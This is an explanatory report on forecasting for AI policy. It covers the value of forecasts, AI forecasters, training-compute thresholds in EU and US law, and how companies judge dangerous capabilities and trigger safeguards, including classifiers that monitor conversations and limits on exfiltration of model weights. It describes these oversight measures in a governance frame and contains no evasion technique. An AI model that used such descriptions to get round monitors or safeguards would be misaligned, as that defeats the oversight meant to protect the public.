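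How much an event would change experts' beliefs can also mislead a government about what to hope for. One of the highest-scoring questions was about AI systems taking important rights away from many people, for instance by freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this kind of event happened by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary online, a reader, Will Aldred, objected that such a "warning shot" might reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of the institute's studies, a similar group thought that warning shots involving many deaths would lower the risk. An event can be evidence that the world is dangerous and also make it safer, and a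 single conditional probability combines the two effects.

### Whether timeline research is overrated

In *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, then working on AI policy at OpenAI, accepted that the timing of AGI is an important subject but argued that more precise forecasts would change few decisions. Whether AGI is coming soon or in several decades, he argued, governments and companies should improve risk assessment, hire competent people, start serious regulation and do basic safety research. He thought only extreme differences, such as one year versus 100, would clearly call for different plans.

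Brundage also thought that timeline research had already made its most useful contribution by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. Slightly better surveys were unlikely to persuade people who still rejected the idea. In Brundage's experience, accurate forecasts also helped less than expected. Brundage and some colleagues had been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this "didn't help us prepare *that* much". They still had to examine each system when it arrived, because they could not have anticipated some of the risks.

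A commenter on the post argued that timelines matter for very expensive projects. For a project that is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles how much is worth spending on it. The commenter's examples included funding a preferred AI company and political spending, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. A technology that needs 30 years to take effect also loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage agreed that funding a company could be more sensitive to timelines than the policies in the post, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. A technical researcher replied that they would choose different problems with a five-year deadline, and guessed that 25 to 50 percent of AI safety researchers might also find better timeline forecasts useful.

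In the dispute over *Enough about AI timelines*, Brundage is right about measures worth taking at any plausible date, and the replies are right about projects whose size or usefulness depends on the date.

Brundage later found a different reason to value forecasts. Brundage now thinks most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. Brundage made that case in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, published the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. It called AI that exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain "almost certain" within a few years and urged comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025.

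A forecast can also persuade other decision-makers, a use the formulas above leave out because they consider only one. Suppose officials put the risk in the invented example at 15 percent, but the legislature puts it at 8 percent and rejects the measure. A published study that raised the legislature's estimate to 12 percent would get the measure passed. By the officials' estimate, that is worth $1 billion, even if they learned nothing new from the study. Forecasts can also help several companies or governments act together when each would take a precaution only if it expected the others to see the same danger.

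*The bottleneck is political will, not research* takes this further, arguing that "we already know enough to act" and that the first step is to agree on the problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* adds that AI policy largely lacks urgency, although AI developers expect transformative systems within a few years. If that is right, explaining existing forecasts to decision-makers may do more good than refining them. But a forecast can persuade people whether or not it is accurate, which gives advocates a reason to choose the most alarming one. If the date passes without the predicted event, the next warning will be less convincing, so forecasters who want to persuade still need to be accurate.

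### What cheap AI forecasters change

Until recently, anyone who wanted a first-rate forecast on their own question had to hire a team of superforecasters, which took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones.

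The lower price matters most for small decisions and for anyone who wants answers to hundreds of questions. In the invented example, speed matters more than price, since a government with $0.5 billion to gain from a study could always have afforded superforecasters. If an AI forecaster could provide the wider study's information in an afternoon, the government would get the study's full value without a year of unprotected risk. The narrow study wouldn't be useful for that decision even if it were free and immediate.

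An accurate AI forecaster may also add less than its record suggests. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* explains that an adviser's value to someone who already has information depends on how good a decision that person can make with both sources, not on the adviser's accuracy alone. If officials and an AI have read the same reports, the AI may mostly repeat what the officials know.

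Advice can make decisions worse if people stop investigating for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives an example in which a person can study a problem before choosing, but doing so takes effort. Adding a rough AI signal lowers the value of the person's decisions by 17.6 percent, yet the person is better off overall because the effort saved outweighs that loss. When an official decides for the public, the public bears the worse decision while only the official saves effort.

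Governments most need forecasts of what their own policies would do. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. They recommend conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

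A correct conditional forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a country is equally likely to face a 5 percent or a 25 percent risk of an AI disaster, and a safety law would cut either risk by a fifth. The government can partly tell which risk it faces, and passes the law 90 percent of the time when the risk is high and 10 percent of the time when it is low. The chance of disaster is then 18.4 percent if the law passes and 7 percent if it doesn't. Anyone who took the difference as the effect of the law would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk.

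To find the true effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike except for the law. Alexander suggests that AI could do this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI. The method works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter, and its results are hard to check because no one can observe what would have happened under the other policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ.

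AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 both gave a 5 percent chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and AI has since solved one. For now, AI forecasters are cheapest and most accurate on ordinary questions, and least reliable on how fast AI will advance and what a given policy would change.

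## Compute thresholds in law

A legislature that regulates AI models by training compute must make three decisions, each of which needs a different kind of forecast. Using compute as a filter requires only a directional forecast that more compute tends to make a model more capable. Choosing the threshold requires an estimate of a specific quantity, such as how much compute a dangerous model takes or how many models a regulator can examine. Planning revisions requires a forecast of a growth rate.

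### Four laws, two numbers

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that it does once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. That threshold was unchanged as of July 27, 2026, according to the *Article 51* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category if it judges the model equally capable.

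*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, lists the duties that the threshold triggers. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their makers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

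American lawmakers settled on a number ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
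| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |

The executive order also had a threshold of 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its number depended on the kind of danger as well as the size of the model. SB 53 adds a test of company size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones above 10²⁶ have lighter duties. (SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had used 10²⁶ too.)

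*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from April 2025 that about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and only two were above 10²⁶.

### Why legislators chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny, because it rises with capability and risk and can be measured. Erben and colleagues describe some practical advantages. A company can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check the figure against a cloud provider's records without seeing how the model works. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

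Training compute can be measured well enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold, unless the model is close to it. One method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, running time and rate of use. Another uses the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ at most by a factor of two. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of two equals roughly five months of growth.

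Outsiders who have to estimate a model's compute from its test scores do worse. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so a regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

### How many models will cross the line

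Erben and colleagues think regulators should use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Whether a compute threshold does that depends on how many models exceed it. Kumar and Manning use a four-step method to forecast that number up to the end of 2028.

1. They project the total compute used for AI. Past data suggest growth of 6.3 times a year, and a forecast made for the *AI 2027* scenario suggests 3.4 times. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1 times a year.
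2. They assume that 40 percent of this compute goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Typically about 90 percent goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9 percent to those in the next factor of ten down.
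4. They assume that the largest model takes between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute, then draw models at random from each size band until they have used up the band's share.

The table gives the median count from 1,000 runs, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The first two columns of counts are running totals, and the last column includes only models released that year.

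| Year | Above 10²⁵ by year's end | Above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median forecast for the total number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. This growth is faster than linear, because the yearly addition increases, but slower than exponential, because the percentage increase falls each year, from 71 percent in 2026 to 41 percent in 2028.

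The intervals are wide, but one end is enough for some decisions. Even the 5th percentile for 2026 is 51 models above 10²⁵, so a regulator with a target of 10 to 20 can reject that threshold without knowing whether the true count is 51 or 119. The same reasoning will soon apply to 10²⁶, whose 5th percentile reaches 27 models by the end of 2027. A regulator that counted only new models would have a little more time, since the median forecast adds 17 models above 10²⁶ in 2026 and 23 in 2027.

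Deciding how many people to hire requires a forecast of the number of models, not just the direction of change. An office with enough staff for 165 models in 2028 would be badly overstretched by 306.

The forecast's totals don't directly give the number of cases the Act covers. Some of the models are available only in China, and the Act may not cover image and video generators or models released before its duties began in August 2025. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which may have duties too.

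### Checking the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent interval. In 2023, for example, 19 models exceeded 10²⁴, while the method gave a median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44. They call this "considerable evidence" for the forecast. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Reproducing those counts is weaker evidence than predicting new ones would be.

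A better check is Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵. Its newest entries date from around mid-2025, when the forecast's median path would have been at 34, halfway between 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. The count is too uncertain to confirm the forecast that closely, because Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. The true number could be anywhere from 33 to 55, or lower if some of the rougher estimates on the main list are too high. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

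Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projects an increase, from about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) to 235 by 2030 (with a range of 61 to 528). Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 is close to Epoch AI's 30, but the two projections are not independent because both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database.

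That database includes only notable models, so it leaves out many smaller ones. When Kumar and Manning shifted more compute toward smaller models to account for this, their median estimate of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359. Erben and colleagues projected the count for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide a range for planning a regulatory office. But all the projections show a fixed threshold covering more and more models, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

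### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, rather than set a fixed compute threshold. In the forecast, the median number of new models this rule would cover stays between 14 and 16 a year.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let T be the year's training compute and s the share used by the largest model, whose size is then sT. Models within a factor of ten of it receive about 0.9T between them, and their typical size is sT/√10, or about 0.32sT. The number of such models is roughly

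0.9T / 0.32sT ≈ 2.8 / s.

T cancels out, so the count now depends on how concentrated the industry is rather than on how fast compute grows. The rule covers five or six models if the largest uses half of the year's training compute, and about 56 if it uses a twentieth.

A relative threshold covers models by their rank in training compute, so a legislature can set one without knowing how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is. A rule covering the 15 largest models, for example, would require only a ranking. However, it would cover 15 models whether there were no dangerous models or 100.

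A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known model's compute reduces legal certainty. Suppose a company plans a model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest known model used 2 × 10²⁶, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ and the company has duties. If a rival then announces a model of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁵ and the duties disappear. The company's legal position depends on a figure it can't control and the rival may keep secret. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might time their disclosures to move the threshold. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would reduce the uncertainty by having the regulator fix the threshold for three months at a time.

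A relative threshold also drops models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a rival trains a larger model. The regulator could keep covering models that had once qualified, but that wouldn't help with new models that fall below the threshold. As training methods improve, these may be more capable than older models above it.

The EU's AI Act awkwardly combines a relative standard with a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues note that it defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. When negotiators agreed on the Act in 2023, that threshold was about a fifth of the compute used to train the year's largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra (about 5 × 10²⁵ operations). It is now about a fiftieth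 of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Restoring the original ratio would require raising the threshold to about 10²⁶.

### How often to revise the number

Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading models grows by a factor of 4 to 6 each year (90 percent interval), so a fixed threshold falls behind by another factor of ten every 15 to 20 months. This estimate is precise enough to show that a review every five years would be much too slow. Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year, and calculate that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling of compute.

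A law that raised the threshold automatically would need a better estimate of compute growth. Over five years, growth of four times a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, and growth of six times a year by nearly 7,800. Regular reviews avoid this problem because officials can correct the threshold each time. Training runs typically take two to six months, so Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds to avoid surprising developers.

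Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also disputed, and the answer depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose leading models' compute grows fivefold a year, while better methods halve the compute needed for any given ability each year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ should rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶ if it is meant to pick out the leading models, but fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ if it is meant to catch every model with a certain ability. These results differ by a factor of 100, and no forecast can settle which to use, because the disagreement is about the aim of the law.

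Erben and colleagues favour a compute threshold that follows the leading models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because that would bring in many older models. As dangerous abilities spread to smaller models, they would rely on other rules instead. They also think some abilities may become less dangerous as society builds defences, which would be another reason to raise the threshold.

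### The dispute over Europe's number

By mid-2025, many people involved with the Act already considered the 10²⁵ threshold out of date. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). For example, Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the present threshold but well below 10²⁶. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, better known for warning about AI's dangers, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on updating the threshold that September.

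In October 2025 the European Commission's research centre published a study by Erben and colleagues in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, on the grounds that 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The recommendation does not bind the Commission.

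LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the broader criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

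The Commission has since expanded the system for applying the threshold but has not changed the threshold itself. In June it appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In July the EU amended the Act and delayed many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original dates. The AI Board, through which national officials advise on the Act, met on November 18. The meeting summary in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) mentions no change to the threshold.

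The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. The article gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware lets more companies train large models, which is a reason to raise it.

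Delay lets companies plan around a stable rule, but the Commission doesn't need to be sure that 10²⁶ is the right threshold before trying it, because the change is easy to reverse.

### When a poor proxy is good enough

Critics of compute thresholds say that compute is a poor guide to danger, and the evidence for this has grown. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its V3 and R1 models. Developers can also improve an existing model after its main training run with little extra compute. A model can do better on hard problems by using more compute on each answer, which doesn't add to its training total. Epoch AI no longer tries to estimate the training compute of such "reasoning" models from their test scores.

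Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They say that compute thresholds would no longer work at all if companies stopped training larger base models and relied on improvements to old ones that needed little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that compute is only used to select models for a closer look. The strength of this reply depends on what happens to a harmless model selected by mistake.

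Suppose, using invented figures, that a threshold covers 100 models, five of which would each cause €10 billion of harm. One law requires developers to report and test every model, which costs €2 million per model and prevents a tenth of the harm. Another law bans all 100 models, which prevents all the harm but deprives society of €2 billion in benefits per model.

| | Reporting and testing | Ban |
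|---|---|---|
| Cost per model covered | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Harm prevented per dangerous model | €1 billion | €10 billion |
| Cost of covering the 95 harmless models | €190 million | €190 billion |
| Net result for all 100 models | gain of €4.8 billion | loss of €150 billion |
| Share that must be dangerous to break even | 0.2 percent | 20 percent |

Of every 100 models that a compute threshold flags as dangerous, 95 are not. That is easily accurate enough for a reporting requirement, which is justified if one flagged model in 500 is dangerous, but not for a ban, which is justified only if one in five is. Reporting would lose this advantage only if it prevented less than about a thousandth of the harm, which is possible if nobody reads the reports.

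The EU's law falls between these two cases. Its duties go well beyond reporting, so wrongly including a model does more harm than it would under the 2023 executive order. But the Commission can evaluate a model before restricting access to it, so this most serious step need not depend on compute alone.

A threshold can also miss dangerous models, which the low cost of reporting does not justify. In the example, leaving out a dangerous model means failing to prevent €1 billion of harm, 500 times the cost of including a harmless one. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps if someone notices them, and so does checking the compute figures that companies declare. Uuk describes an open letter from November in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those figures.

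If the developer's €2 million were the only cost, this imbalance would favour a low threshold. But regulators' time is also limited, and examining harmless models leaves less of it for dangerous ones. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10²⁵ and 24 above 10²⁶, so the unit would have about half a person per model at the lower threshold and one and a half at the higher.

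The Commission could use both thresholds. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, so the Commission could, for example, ask for a short notification above 10²⁵ and reserve full evaluation for models above 10²⁶. Notification takes so little effort that wrongly including many models would be acceptable, and its threshold could stay where it is for years. The threshold for full evaluation has to be set according to the number of staff available, and would need regular revision.

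## Company safeguards triggered by dangerous capabilities

Legislators use training compute to decide which models need closer examination. The companies that build the models do much of this examination, and several have promised to add specific safeguards if they find particular dangers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define that point mainly by what a model can do.

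### From threshold to safeguard

A commitment of this kind has four steps.

1. The company sets a threshold by describing a dangerous ability. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. *CB Threat Models*, an online guide to the policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training.
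2. The company tests each new model, for instance with questions about laboratory work and with biologists who try to get dangerous help from it.
3. People at the company judge whether the results mean that the model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, the company applies the safeguards it promised.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's promised safeguards for this kind of danger, which in May 2025 were called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Separate AI models monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company also limits how fast data can leave its servers. Because a model's weights are very large files, this limit would make them take longer to steal and give the company a better chance of noticing.

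The judgement in the third step is the hardest part, because tests seldom show exactly how dangerous a model is.

### Why "we cannot rule it out" is enough

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition can apply when testers can only narrow a model's true ability to a range.

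| What the testers can say | Finding | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| u is well below T | The model is below the threshold | No |
| ℓ is below T, but u is not well below it | The company can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold | Yes |
| ℓ is at or above T | The model has reached the threshold | Yes |

The answer in the last column depends only on u, the upper bound, so the company doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, or even decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

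In 2025 a reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same on the day of release, but Anthropic may remove them from a model treated as if it had reached ASL-3 if it later finds that the model is far enough below the threshold.

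It is hard to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that tests give only a lower bound, since better prompts or further training could bring out more. A company therefore has to judge how much its testers may have missed. Without that judgement, it could never rule out a dangerous capability and would have to apply every safeguard to every model.

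The rule also depends on a rough estimate of risk, because someone had to judge how much harm a capability like CB-1 could cause before deciding that it justified filters and better security.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold to need no new safeguards. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come near the threshold soon. This directional forecast was enough for Anthropic to start work on new safeguards, so that they would be ready in time and it could find their faults early.

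In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and it continued testing after the release. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It remarked that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. If the company had insisted on a firm answer before applying the safeguards, it would have had to delay the release or go without them during the period of greatest doubt.

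OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. Under OpenAI's policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and the test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven outside experts thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience, but it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

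OpenAI gave it the "High" rating anyway, partly because small improvements add up. Suppose the threshold is ten points above the score of some early model, and each new model gains three. No single gain looks alarming, but the fourth new model passes the threshold. A company that compared each model only with the one before would miss the cumulative gain.

Fortune (2025) quotes a defender of the decision who could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

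### What the novice trial says about false alarms

Both companies may have been too cautious. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group had AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with almost 7 percent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

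If the models of that time gave novices no useful help, the safeguards were unnecessary. In that case, the company pays for extra computing without need, and the filters block some people's legitimate questions. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" and expected the filters to wrongly block messages in only a narrow range of traffic. It also offers exemptions to vetted organisations. These burdens are small, and the company can end them by switching the filters off.

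However, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect from the models, because only about nine people in the two groups together completed the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.6. The models may therefore have slightly hindered people, or they may have more than doubled their chances of success.

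To see whether that is precise enough, suppose the safeguards cost $100 million a year, an attack would cost $100 billion, and the safeguards would prevent half of the attacks the model makes possible (these figures are invented). The safeguards are then worth having if the model raises the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. No trial with 153 volunteers could detect a change that small, and a laboratory trial can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. The result is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the danger from mid-2025 models, but it does little to justify removing a cheap safeguard.

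The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about half a year after the experiment ended, and by then the companies had released stronger systems. People may also get better at using AI with experience. A trial that takes this long is more useful for deciding whether to keep an old safeguard than whether to release a new model.

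### The judgements of 2026

More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still had not settled whether any model reaches the lower threshold. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it is difficult to conclude "with full confidence" that one does. Treating models as if they had reached the threshold began as a provisional precaution and is now normal practice. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that were treated the same way.

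Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons rather than known ones. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on summaries of papers, and made errors that a non-expert would miss. Anthropic still put part of its response in place by restricting access to some of the model's biological research abilities. Acting before the threshold is reached is sensible when a model may be close to it.

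For weaker models, Anthropic relied on a capability ranking instead of a full set of tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5, so if Opus 5.5 is below the higher threshold, Haiku 5.5 should be too. This inference is valid only if Haiku 5.5 is also weaker at the dangerous ability itself. On one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat two stronger models. Anthropic still cleared it because it had trouble with using those predictions to design new sequences and with longer research tasks.

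In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing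 work.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it. Each new model scores a little higher, the company decides the score is not yet high enough, and this could continue until one model is suddenly good enough. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz writes. Part of the worry is that users could find a way around a model's present weaknesses after its release, which a test done before release would not show. Repeating the tests on models already in use and publishing the threshold score would help.

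A company can also reword its own thresholds, which makes them less binding. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Version 3.3 of the policy instead covers models that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but substituting for such specialists sounds like a harder test to meet than helping a team that already has experts.

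### How a safety margin replaces measurement

An exact measurement is unnecessary when a model's capabilities are far below a dangerous level. METR has used this reasoning in its reports on new models. In 2025 it estimated that GPT-5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes. The 95 percent interval was wide, from about one hour to about four and a half, but METR thought even the upper end was well short of what a catastrophe would require.

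Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins when a model can manage 40-hour tasks. If u is the upper end of the estimate, T is the dangerous level and d is the time in which the length of task doubles, the margin lasts for

d × log₂(T / u).

With u at 4.5 hours and T at 40, the margin is about 3.2 doublings. It lasts 22 months if the length doubles every seven months, but only 13 if it doubles every four. The margin has to cover measurement error and any progress before the next test, so faster progress requires a wider margin or more frequent tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as also assessing near-future models, and predicts that extending the approach to much more capable models will take considerable work.

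By 2026 one of these margins had nearly disappeared. Anthropic judges whether AI has reached its threshold for automating AI research partly by whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. On an internal test of engineering problems, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent, well below the 85 percent that Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace its research staff. The company was much closer to a doubled pace of progress. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

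Nobody can measure such an acceleration to within 2 percent. METR's range for the overall acceleration at Anthropic was 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. These figures cover acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic's test counts only the part due to AI. A range this wide can't settle whether acceleration has reached the threshold of two, though it would have been precise enough for a threshold of ten.

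In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. The warning must also prompt some action. When Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automated research, Mowshowitz objected strongly.

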